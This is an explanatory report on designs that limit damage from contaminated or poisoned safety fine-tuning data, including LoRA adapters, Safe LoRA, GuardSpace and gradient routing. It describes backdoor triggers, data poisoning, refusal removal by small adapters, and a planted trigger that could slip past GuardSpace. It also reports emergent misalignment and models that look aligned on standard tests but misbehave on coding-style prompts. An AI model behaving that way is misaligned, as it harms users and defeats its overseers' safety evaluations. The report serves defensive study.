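# Architectural choices that limit the damage from contaminated safety fine-tuning data

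## Contaminated safety data and how its damage is measured

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This sets the model's parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Safety fine-tuning is the part of fine-tuning that aims to teach safe behavior, such as declining to explain how to drug someone's drink.

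Some examples in safety fine-tuning data are wrong. A hurried annotator may mark a harmful answer as good, or an attacker may insert conversations written to teach bad behavior. The training procedure treats every example alike, so the model can learn from the bad ones too. Developers can clean the data, and they can also choose a design that limits the damage. They can leave the original parameters alone and train a small add-on, steer suspect examples toward parameters that are later deleted, lock certain layers, or put safety behavior in a separate module. It is still unclear how much these designs help compared with better data and better training objectives.

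Safety examples come in two common formats. A demonstration is a request with one answer, and training raises the probability of that answer. A preference pair is a request with two answers, marked "chosen" and "rejected", and training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular method for training on pairs. Collections vary widely in size. The Safety-Tuned Llama set has 2,483 demonstrations, according to *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), while Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, gathered safe-or-unsafe labels for 333,963 question-answer pairs.

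### What changes inside the model

Full fine-tuning may change every parameter. An adapter is a small set of new parameters that a developer adds to the model and trains while the existing ones, the base weights, stay frozen. The commonest adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices, and LoRA replaces each matrix W that the developer selects with

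W + (α/r)BA

W is frozen. B and A are thin trainable matrices, r is the rank (the inner dimension they share), and α is a constant that the developer sets before training to scale the adapter's contribution.

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so the adapter has 131,072 trainable numbers, or 0.8% as many. But BA can change the layer's output along at most 16 independent directions, while full fine-tuning could change it along all 4,096.

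Real safety training uses settings like these. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained three models of eight or nine billion parameters with rank 16 and α = 32, which doubles the product BA. They attached adapters only to the query and value matrices of the attention mechanism, which relates the words of a text to one another.

An adapter can change a model's behavior even though the original weights are frozen. For an input x, the layer now computes Wx + (α/r)BAx, and every later layer receives the sum. Suppose that, in a simplified model, Wx gives "refuse" a score of 2.0 and "comply" a score of 1.0 whenever a request is harmful. A rank-1 adapter is enough to subtract 1.5 from the "refuse" score and add 1.5 to the "comply" score. The totals become 0.5 and 2.5, so the model complies although W is unchanged.

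Freezing the original weights guarantees that the original model can be recovered by switching the adapter off. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2026) use this during training by running the model a second time with the adapter off, so they can compare the model being trained with the original. Switching the adapter off permanently also discards any useful safety behavior it had learned.

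### Random, systematic and planted errors

When an annotator clicks the wrong button, the error is random with respect to the content of the request, so correct labels on similar requests counteract it. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in HH-RLHF, a set of 160,800 training pairs from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers searched for pairs whose labels clashed with those of similar pairs, had a language model confirm the errors, and trained a nine-billion-parameter model on the full set, including the errors. The trained model agreed with the recorded label on 71% of clean pairs but only 41% of the confirmed errors, which is below chance even though it had trained on them. The labels on similar pairs had outweighed the errors, but the result somewhat overstates this effect because the errors were selected for clashing with similar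 pairs.

Systematic errors are harder for correct labels to outweigh. If annotators mark every answer about forged prescriptions as safe, the labels on that subject are consistent, and the model learns to treat all such answers as safe. Human errors tend to be systematic. Models tolerate artificial random noise fairly well, but *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports that this tolerance does not extend to human errors, because they correlate with the text and a model can learn the correlation.

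Planted examples come from an attacker. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common version, in which the attacker can add examples to the fine-tuning data but cannot directly change the model's parameters. These examples can be few in number but consistent with one another. Audits of public datasets give no useful estimate of how common they are, because a competent attacker writes examples that pass inspection.

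Estimates of how many labels are honest mistakes vary widely with the method. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, compared each label with the labels of similar texts and flagged those that didn't fit. Their algorithm flagged 6.96% of labels in BeaverTails, 4.46% in SafeRLHF (a dataset from the same group) and 12.36% in Anthropic's Red-Team conversations, in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. By comparison, the test sets of ten popular datasets, including ImageNet and Amazon Reviews, average 3.4% wrong labels, according to earlier work cited in *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026).

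The algorithm's counts are approximate because it flags some correct labels and misses some errors. Zhu and colleagues had people recheck the toxicity labels on 2,000 online comments from a separate collection. They confirmed 415 errors among the 1,000 labels the algorithm had flagged and found another 189 among the 1,000 it had not flagged.

A safety label often has no agreed right answer. The BeaverTails team employed more than 70 crowdworkers, who had to check each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm before labeling it safe. They agreed on the label 81.68% of the time. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, examined a BeaverTails release with 11,088 distinct pairs, each of which appears more than once, and found that 3,075 (28%) have conflicting labels on different copies. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) sorts such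 disagreements into slips, such as judging the question instead of the answer; vague rules, such as those about requests framed as hypothetical; and differences in values, such as those about sexual content. Only the slips are errors in the ordinary sense. A dataset that followed one company's policy exactly would look contaminated under another company's policy.

The largest figures arise when developers use labels for something the annotators were never asked to judge. For the "harmless" part of HH-RLHF, annotators saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read 4,200 of the less harmful answers by hand and judged 43.7% of them still harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to produce a useful answer, and 11.8% were proper refusals and explanations.

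Kumar and colleagues used a language model as a judge and found that 82.2% of the chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF were unsafe. The annotators had done their job, which was to compare answers, but a developer who uses the chosen answers as demonstrations of good behavior introduces a large systematic error. This mistake is plausible because the standard recipe that Chehbouni and colleagues followed begins by fine-tuning on the chosen answers before DPO.

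### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful examples can make it misbehave broadly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each answered with code that had a security hole. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, its answers suggested self-harm and included racist and sexist views, as Kaczér and colleagues recount.

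One control trained the model on matching requests with secure code, to test whether coding data alone could cause broad misalignment. Another kept the insecure answers but added an educational context to the requests. That model did not become broadly misaligned by default, but *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that it still wrote insecure code about as often as the misaligned model. So the vulnerable code alone does not seem to cause the broad misalignment. Training on unexplained sabotage probably changes what kind of assistant the model imitates much more than training on a teaching exercise does.

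*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found that misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on the study's own alignment benchmark, by 19.5 on TruthfulQA (a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods) and by 23.1 on a test of deception. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also repeated the experiment and found that alignment fell in all four model families it covered, two from OpenAI and two from the Chinese Qwen series. It used Betley and colleagues' eight open-ended questions, with 30 answers to each, scored by GPT-4o.

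The effect does not appear in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites an earlier study that found no effect in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on insecure code. Kaczér and colleagues note that the original effect was much weaker in small models than in GPT-4o, although later work produced it in a half-billion-parameter model with a rank-1 adapter. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also found that models that started out better aligned lost more alignment (a correlation of −0.60), which is a concern for anyone fine-tuning a model that is already fairly safe.

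Training on data other than code can also produce this outcome. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it after training on wrong advice about subjects including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice. This is a problem for filtering, because reviewers are most likely to miss subtle errors.

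The data in these experiments differs considerably from contaminated safety data. The insecure code wasn't meant to teach safety, and every example in the harmful set was bad. A contaminated safety dataset usually mixes bad examples with many good ones, and how many bad examples it takes to cause harm is a separate question.

### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is harmful behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary safety tests miss the backdoor. Early triggers were rare words, but Li and colleagues list later ones that include long text templates, topics and a switch of language.

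Even without an attacker, a model can learn to misbehave mainly on certain kinds of prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models trained on insecure code mixed with ordinary harmless data could look aligned on the standard questions but misbehave when the prompt resembled a coding task. The tests included wrapping each question in a small web application's template and adding a note that the user was a Python programmer. The educational control model from the insecure-code experiment has the same weakness. *Inoculation Prompting* found that it gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time when its instructions included the line "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", whereas the original model gave none with the same line.

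### Four measures and an illustrative case

A developer might have 1,000 safety examples, each a harmful request with an answer. The model refuses in 950 of them and complies in the other 50, all of which concern forged prescriptions. The size is realistic for a small safety dataset, and the 5% contamination rate is close to what Zhu and colleagues flagged in SafeRLHF and BeaverTails. The example is harsher than real contamination at the same rate, because some real labeling errors teach needless refusal, while all 50 of these teach the model to comply with harmful requests.

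The developer trains one model on this set and a second on a clean version, with the 50 answers corrected. The developer then tests both on 500 harmful requests on other subjects. The last row of the table covers a case in which an attacker planted the 50 examples and put the same odd phrase into each request. All the numbers are invented.

| Measure | What it is | Counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
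| Dose | Number or share of contaminated examples in the training data | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
| Spread | Rate of harmful answers outside the contaminated subject, minus the clean model's rate | 60 of 500, against 10 of 500 | 12% − 2% = 10 points |
| Residue | Rate of harmful answers after removal of the suspect module, minus the clean model's rate | 25 of 500, against 10 of 500 | 5% − 2% = 3 points |
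| Rate of harm under a trigger | Share of harmful answers when the prompt contains the trigger | 150 of 200 | 75% |

No model scores zero, even after clean training, so without the subtraction the developer would blame the 50 examples for failures that the other 950 did not fix.

Spread counts only harm outside the contaminated subject. If the contaminated data is about forging prescriptions, a model that helps forge them has simply learned from that data, but one that also helps with arson shows spread. The boundary between subjects can be unclear (forged passports might or might not count as a different subject), so researchers have to state where they drew it.

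Small differences are hard to measure precisely with 500 requests per model. The remaining spread of 3 points has a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 5.3 points, so the true value could be close to zero or half the original spread. The rate under a trigger needs a separate test, because a model with an effective backdoor could show a spread of zero and still do harm three times out of four when the trigger phrase appears.

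### Why published rates do not line up

Few studies report these four measures. Most instead report refusal rates, the share of answers that a judge calls harmful, or misalignment rates, and no formula converts one into another. Li and colleagues say that studies of fine-tuning attacks are hard to compare partly because they use different metrics.

A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Subtracting it from 100% does not give the rate of harm, because an answer that isn't a refusal can still be harmless. It can be gibberish, or a request for more detail, like many of the winning answers that Chehbouni and colleagues read.

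How harmful a model's answers appear depends on the judge, which is usually another model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) checked one such judge, the classifier WildGuard, against two human annotators. Accuracy was 88%, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.517. The classifier tended to flag harmless answers as harmful. On one set of adversarial prompts, the annotators considered only 58% of the flagged answers harmful, and many flagged answers were refusals. If a judge with that record had counted the 60 harmful answers in the table, only about 35 would actually be harmful.

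The results also depend on which judge is used. In the test portion of HH-RLHF, Song and colleagues' main judge confirmed 191 labeling errors. At least two of three language models confirmed 118 of them, and all three confirmed 38. Human judges are not fully reliable either. In *BabelSafe* (2026), individual annotators matched the dataset's own safety label on 72.6% of model responses.

Misalignment rates are measured with different questions from refusal rates. The eight used in the insecure-code work are open-ended and contain no harmful request to refuse. A model could therefore refuse every harmful request and still suggest self-harm in response to everyday questions, giving it a perfect refusal rate and a bad misalignment rate. Thirty answers to each question make 240 answers, but they cover only eight questions, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

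A useful comparison is between two designs trained on the same contaminated examples and tested with the same questions and the same judge. If these differ between studies, a 10-point rise in one and a 20-point rise in another do not show that the first design contained the harm better.

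## The case for freezing the base weights and training an adapter

If a developer discovers after full fine-tuning that the safety data contained bad examples, their effects are hard to undo because training has altered billions of weights that the model's other abilities also depend on. With LoRA, the developer can remove the adapter to restore the original model. This works without finding the bad examples, however many there were and however well an attacker hid them.

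Freezing the base weights W guarantees only that the developer can recover the starting model by detaching the adapter. It does not limit how badly the model behaves while the adapter is attached. The developer loses little by detaching if the starting model was a chat model that already refused most harmful requests, but if it was a raw pretrained model, detaching leaves the developer with a model that never learned to refuse.

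A developer who used full fine-tuning could get the same guarantee by keeping a backup of the original weights, but an adapter is more convenient. Rank-16 adapters on the query and value matrices of a 32-layer model with 4,096-wide layers hold about 8.4 million numbers, or 17 megabytes at two bytes each, while a seven-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes. Because the adapter file is so small, the developer can switch it off on a running model, compare answers with and without it, and drop one suspect adapter while keeping others. All this requires keeping the adapter separate from W, because a merged adapter is harder to switch off.

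### Does a low-rank change disturb less?

A low-rank change should disturb less of what the model already does, because it responds to only a few input directions. The adapter adds a multiple of BAx to a layer's output, so it has no effect on any input x for which Ax = 0. At rank 16, with inputs of 4,096 numbers, this holds for at least 4,080 independent directions. But real inputs usually include some of the other 16 directions, and training fits those 16 to the training examples.

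Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, tested the idea by training Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics. They measured learning with problems from those fields, and forgetting with three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science. After training on programming instructions, a rank-64 LoRA model forgot less than a fully fine-tuned one, averaging 0.509 on the forgetting tests against 0.414. It also learned less, solving 41.7% of the programming problems against 49.7% for full fine-tuning at its best. Rank 256 closed that gap, but in mathematics it forgot almost as much as full fine-tuning did. Full fine-tuning produced weight changes with a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings allow.

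LoRA might therefore forget less simply because it learns less. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, tested this with RoBERTa, a small model that reached equal accuracy under both methods on six classification tasks, and found that LoRA still forgot less. They then analyzed the weights with singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions, each with a strength. Full fine-tuning mostly adjusted existing directions, while LoRA added strong new ones, which they call intruder dimensions.

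These new directions caused much of the forgetting that did occur. In one Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, the researchers cut the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its strength. This reduced forgetting by a third and accuracy by 0.1%. LoRA's advantage also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At high learning rates, LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning.

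*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) is the most serious challenge to the idea that LoRA forgets less. Liu and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning across many learning rates, not just the one that learned best. For full fine-tuning, they used the same optimizer (the rule that turns training errors into parameter changes) as in pretraining. For every LoRA model they trained from GPT-2, some fully fine-tuned model learned at least as much and forgot less. They found the same pattern with Llama-2-7B. They also reproduced the 2024 result when they considered only the best learning rate for each method. So LoRA probably does forget less at the settings most people use, but a developer can get the same benefit from full fine-tuning by lowering the learning rate.

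These tests measure general ability, which a model can retain even if it stops refusing harmful requests. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) measured refusals directly in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on ordinary tasks, then sent them harmful requests, both plainly and through three kinds of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals). The table gives the average percentage of requests that the models did not refuse.

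| Starting model | Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | School math problems | 20.8 | 25.9 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | School math problems | 10.0 | 21.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety-tuned by the researchers | School math problems | 8.8 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Competition math | 9.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Competition math | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | News classification | 14.5 | 7.5 |

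LoRA did worse in three cases and better in three. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because LoRA used a higher learning rate, as is usual. Still, it gives no reason to expect that a low-rank update alone will protect refusals, which is a separate question from whether low rank narrows emergent misalignment.

### Restricting the direction of the update

In plain LoRA, training determines the direction of the update, but three newer methods restrict it. All three were designed for a developer who takes a model that already refuses harmful requests and fine-tunes it for another task, perhaps on data that includes some harmful examples. The restrictions are less suited to using LoRA for the safety training itself, as Kumar and colleagues did.

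Safe LoRA, from Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, takes its directions from earlier safety training. For each layer, the developer subtracts the weights of the original pretrained model from those of the safety-trained chat model and builds a projection matrix from the difference:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

After ordinary LoRA training, the developer compares each layer's update ΔW with its projection CΔW. If the two are too dissimilar, CΔW replaces ΔW.

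If safety training moved a layer with two outputs only along v = (3, 4), then C = vvᵀ/25, which has rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). If an adapter changes the output by (2, −1), the projection of that change is (0.24, 0.32). The cosine similarity between the two is 0.18, below the threshold of 0.35 that Hsu and colleagues used in one experiment, so the projection replaces the update, whose length shrinks from 2.24 to 0.4. A change of (1, 2) has the projection (1.32, 1.76) and a similarity of 0.98, so it stays as it is.

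The example also shows a weakness in Safe LoRA. A push of (−3, −4) would exactly reverse the safety training, but its projection is also (−3, −4), so the similarity is 1 and the push passes unchanged. Projection keeps all movement along the line through v, in either direction, so Safe LoRA can help only if harmful training pushes the model off that line.

In a real layer, V is a large matrix. If it is square and invertible, the exact formula gives the identity matrix and changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues used a faster approximation for their main results, VVᵀ divided by the overall size of V, which gives more weight to the directions that safety training changed most.

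The same comparison can also be used to inspect the adapter file. On a similarity score summed over layers, an adapter trained on harmless instructions scored 0.80, one trained on 1,000 dialogue summaries plus 100 harmful examples scored 0.73, and one trained only on harmful examples scored 0.45. The purely harmful adapter stands out, but the mixed one is much closer to the harmless one, and some of the 0.07 gap between those two may arise because they were trained on different tasks.

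GuardSpace, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, restricts which inputs the adapter can respond to. The developer runs several hundred harmful prompts through the model and records the inputs X that reach each layer. A matrix P then keeps only the input directions that these prompts do not use, so PX = 0. The trained adapter enters the layer as BAP, which gives

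(W′ + BAP)X = W′X

where W′ is the frozen part of the layer. Whatever values B and A take, the layer's output on the recorded inputs stays the same. This is a real guarantee, but it covers only those inputs. A new harmful prompt has the same protection only if it uses the same directions. Real prompts also rarely leave a direction completely unused, so in practice the developer may have to count weakly used directions as unused, which makes the guarantee approximate.

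Kim and colleagues' weight-space reparameterization also starts from the layer inputs that safety examples produce. Suppose a layer computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and harmful prompts produce the input (0.6, 0.8). If only w₂ is frozen, raising w₁ by 1 still changes the output by 0.6. The method therefore rotates the coordinates so that one coefficient applies to the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the other to the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6). Freezing the first coefficient fixes the output on harmful prompts, and training can change the second freely.

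In a full-sized layer, the developer freezes the 10% of rotated coefficients that most affect the loss on safety examples and trains the rest, which changes the base weights. A LoRA version freezes 30% of the entries in B and the rotated A, but no direction stays exactly fixed because the update depends on the product of the two matrices.

GuardSpace and the LoRA version of reparameterization both make it harder to recover the original weights W. They begin by moving part of W into the adapter and freezing the remainder. In GuardSpace, the remainder is W′ = W − B₀A₀P, where B₀ and A₀ are the adapter's starting values. Detaching the adapter leaves W′, so the developer needs either those starting values or a backup to restore W.

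### Results at different doses

Hsu et al. and Zhang et al. varied the share of harmful examples in the training data for Llama-2-7B-Chat. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov et al. (2026) tested Safe LoRA on two newer models with 1,000 harmful examples among 20,000. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully or did not refuse. Zhang et al. used a classifier to judge harm, while the other two groups searched for refusal phrases, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

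| Experiment | Harmful share of data | Plain LoRA | Safe LoRA | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | 10% | 18.2 | 12.0 | |
| | 30% | 66.7 | 8.8 | |
| | 50% | 80.9 | 10.3 | |
| | 100% | 95.8 | 3.0 | |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0% | 8.8 | 8.8 | 2.8 |
| | 5% | 40.8 | 22.8 | 1.2 |
| | 10% | 56.0 | 36.0 | 3.6 |
| | 15% | 34.0 | 33.2 | 2.8 |
| | 20% | 60.0 | 40.8 | 2.4 |
| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 5% | 60.6 | 62.1 | |
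| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B | 5% | 48.9 | 4.0 | |

Plain LoRA offers little protection even at a 5% dose. Its rate fell from 56% to 34% as the dose rose from 10% to 15%, which suggests that individual training runs vary a lot, so small gaps between methods mean little.

Safe LoRA's results depend heavily on who ran the test. In their own experiments, Hsu and colleagues projected 7 layers when 10% of the data was harmful, 18 at 30% and 34 at 50%. A developer who doesn't know the share of harmful data cannot adjust the number of layers this way. On the purely harmful data they projected every layer. The model's attack success rate was then the same as before fine-tuning, and its general quality score was almost unchanged. The projection probably erased nearly everything the adapter learned, which is a good result when all of it was harmful.

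Safe LoRA had no effect on Llama-3.2-3B in the later test, although it worked well on Gemma-3-4B. The two groups that compared it with their own methods may have tuned it less carefully, but a method that needs careful tuning for each model is risky when the contamination is unknown. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues propose a gentler version that keeps the part of the update that fits the alignment directions on both the input and output sides, and shrinks the rest according to its size. This brought the rate below 2% on both models. They describe it as a practical correction, not a formal guarantee of safe behavior.

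GuardSpace has the best results by dose, with rates close to the original model's 2.4% throughout. Most of the protection comes from the restriction on inputs. Without it, the rate at a 10% dose rose from 3.6% to 52%, while removing the special starting values for the adapter raised it only to 5.2%. The rate also depended on the number of prompts used to build P. It was 24.8% with 120 prompts and between 4% and 6% with more than 220.

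The main experiments on weight-space reparameterization used ordinary task data with no planted harmful examples, so they don't test how well the method protects against contaminated data. For Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on school math problems, the method cut the rate of unrefused requests from 20.8% to 6.9% under full fine-tuning, and from 25.9% to 7.4% under LoRA. Accuracy on the math problems fell by two to three points. Most of the gain came from freezing rather than the rotation, because freezing the most safety-relevant weights in the original coordinates cut the rate under full fine-tuning to 9.2%. For LoRA on news classification, the method gave no benefit (8.0% with it, 7.5% without).

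### The objection that a small adapter can remove refusal

Critics of this design can point out that a small adapter trained on a few examples can undo safety training. Hsu and colleagues trained adapters with about 0.06% as many parameters as the model on 100 examples, all of them harmful. The share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse rose from 3% to 96%, compared with 95% after full fine-tuning on the same examples. Refusing or complying is a simple choice that a low-rank change can flip, so limiting the number of trainable parameters does not prevent this damage.

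One reply is that a contaminated safety dataset, unlike an all-harmful one, consists mostly of correct refusals. When Hsu and colleagues added safety examples equal to 10% of the harmful set, the rate fell from 96% to 1%. This is encouraging, but the drop came from the correct examples, which would probably help under full fine-tuning as well.

The other reply is that the restricted methods limit the direction of the change as well as its size, and GuardSpace's results show that this can work. However, each method relies on something the developer already trusts. Safe LoRA needs a chat model whose earlier safety training was sound, GuardSpace needs a model that already responds well to harmful prompts, and reparameterization needs correct safety examples. It may not need many, since Kim and colleagues got similar results using only a tenth of their safety data to choose which coefficients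 to freeze. The objection therefore refutes the claim that freezing the base weights prevents harm, but the developer can still recover the base model exactly by removing the adapter.

### The 1,000-example case

In the illustrative case, 50 of 1,000 safety examples teach the model to help with forged prescriptions, and we invented a figure of 10 points for the spread. Zhang and colleagues also tested 50 harmful examples in a set of 1,000. With plain LoRA, the rate of harmful answers rose 32 points, from 8.8% with clean data to 40.8%. That rise is probably too large for the prescription case, because their other 950 examples were math problems, which did nothing to reinforce refusal. It also isn't a clean measure of spread, because the test did not exclude the subjects of the harmful examples.

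The benefit of detaching the adapter depends on the starting model. If that was a chat model that gives harmful answers to 4% of the test requests, the residue is 4% − 2% = 2 points. If it was a raw pretrained model that gives harmful answers to 40% of them, the residue is 38 points, and the developer would have been better off keeping the contaminated adapter, which gives harmful answers to 12%. (These rates are also invented.) Detaching makes most sense as the first step of a repair, in which the developer removes the adapter, corrects the 50 examples and trains a new adapter on the base weights, which the bad examples did not change.

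The restricted methods are a poor fit if these 1,000 examples are the model's first safety training. GuardSpace would hold the responses to harmful prompts fixed, which would keep the model from learning the 950 good refusals as well as the 50 bad answers. Safe LoRA would have no trustworthy chat model to compute V from. Both are more useful if the model is already safe and the 1,000 examples only supplement its earlier training, although GuardSpace would still prevent much of the intended improvement.

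The case is harder if an attacker planted the 50 requests and put the same odd phrase in each. That phrase could produce inputs in directions that ordinary harmful prompts do not use, and GuardSpace does not restrict the adapter in those directions. Detaching the adapter would still remove the backdoor, but the developer would first need a reason to suspect there was one.

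## The case for sending suspect examples to parameters that are later deleted

Detaching an adapter discards everything it learned, including the 950 good refusals in the illustrative case. Gradient routing aims to discard only the harmful part. Before training, the developer sets aside some parameters for suspect examples. Examples labeled "suspect" can change only those parameters, which the developer deletes after training.

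Filtering cannot remove bad examples that nobody has identified, but gradient routing may limit the harm they do. The parameters set aside for suspect examples may also absorb much of what the unidentified ones teach, so deleting those parameters may remove that harm too. A developer who could identify every bad example would not need gradient routing, because leaving those examples out is simpler.

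### Add, mask, train, delete

For each training example, the computer works out a gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error. Ordinary training then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Gradient routing multiplies each movement by a mask:

θⱼ ← θⱼ − η · mⱼ(x) · gⱼ(x)

θⱼ is one parameter, gⱼ(x) is its gradient on example x, and η is the learning rate. The developer sets the mask mⱼ(x) according to the label on x. A mask of 1 gives an ordinary update, and a mask of 0 leaves the parameter as it was. In the basic method the mask affects only learning, so the model still uses all its parameters to make each prediction.

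The procedure has four steps:

1. Add new parameters to the model, such as extra neurons in some layers.
2. Choose the masks. Suspect examples get 1 for the new parameters and 0 for the original ones, while all other examples get 1 everywhere.
3. Train on all the data, including the suspect examples.
4. Delete the new parameters.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. Its version is looser than the formula because it masks the gradient partway through the gradient's calculation and only in a few layers. It also allows negative masks, which make the original parameters worse at predicting suspect text.

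Their main test used a 28-million-parameter model and a collection of children's stories. They wanted the model to predict stories well except those that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, which made up a fifth of the collection. When the researchers labeled only some of these forest stories, routing removed more of the unwanted knowledge than filtering did. Nardo (2025), in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, reports that with half of the forest stories labeled, error on them rose by about 0.5 with routing and 0.3 with filtering. With a quarter labeled, it rose by about 0.25 with routing and 0.15 with filtering. Routing also made predictions worse on all the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of data routed.

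The labels can also be much narrower than the knowledge they help remove. In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed just 20 tokens (words or parts of words) related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to reserved neurons. They deleted those neurons, repaired the model with some general text, and then tried to restore the knowledge by training on two virology texts. Error on virology was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 higher on general text. The virology increase was 0.171 when they excluded the 20 tokens, so the reserved neurons had learned much more virology than the labels covered.

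### How much leaks when labels are missing

Nardo argues that if the reserved parameters already hold a dangerous fact, the model can use them when the same fact appears in unlabeled text, so training won't push it to store a second copy elsewhere. A commenter on the essay doubted this, expecting the learning to spread back through the reserved parameters into earlier layers, and gave a 63% chance that the rest of the network would still learn significantly more of the bad behavior than under filtering.

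*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a stricter method called Selective Gradient Masking. It reserves some neurons and attention heads in every layer and masks each parameter's update directly, as in the formula, so a labeled example cannot change any of the parameters that will be kept. Unlabeled examples update everything. Examples the developer is confident are harmless train the rest of the model with the reserved parameters switched off, so that it learns to work without them.

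The researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing the Spanish. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer, then withheld the labels from some of the Spanish stories. After deletion, they asked how much Spanish text an ordinary model would have to read to know as much Spanish as their model still did. Dividing that by the amount of unlabeled Spanish gives the leakage. With 20% of the Spanish unlabeled, the model had read 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens and retained as much as an ordinary model learns from 965,000:

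965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

With routing, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabeled. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns fully from any Spanish text the filter misses. Filtering matched routing only when the labels covered every Spanish story. Routing's leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though even the largest is tiny by current standards.

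Spanish is unusually easy to tell apart from English, and the missing labels were a random sample. In a second experiment, more realistic on both counts, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. Articles on other topics contain some biology, so the labels missed a good deal of it. Routing still removed more biology knowledge than a filter that dropped all biology articles. It also removed slightly more than a filter that dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well, while keeping more knowledge of those three subjects.

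Routing made general learning less efficient, as if the model had received about 5% less computation, but the removal was hard to reverse. Retraining took 350 steps to restore the lost biology knowledge, as many as after the stricter filter. It took only 50 steps when a finished model had instead been trained to forget that knowledge.

### One module for each subject

A developer may want several removable parts, for example one for each data supplier. GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, comes from Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. It adds small modules to every layer beside a large core, so that the output is

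h_out = E_core(h_in) + m₁E₁(h_in) + … + mₖEₖ(h_in)

where each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. A virology text switches on the core and the virology module. It always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiments). Updating the core less often isolates the subject better, at some cost to the model's general ability. General text sometimes switches on a random module as well, which teaches the core to work with or without it.

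Roland and colleagues trained models with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They scored each model by its compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would have produced the same error. After a subject's module is deleted, a lower ratio on that subject means more of the knowledge was removed. Even perfect filtering does not bring the ratio to zero, because a model learns from general text much of what it needs to predict specialized text.

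In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting modules gave nearly the same results as training without the data. With both methods, the gap with an ordinary model on the deleted subjects widened as size increased. Roland and colleagues add in a blog post that larger models still know more about those subjects in absolute terms. The evidence is thinner for the two largest sizes, which had only one run each.

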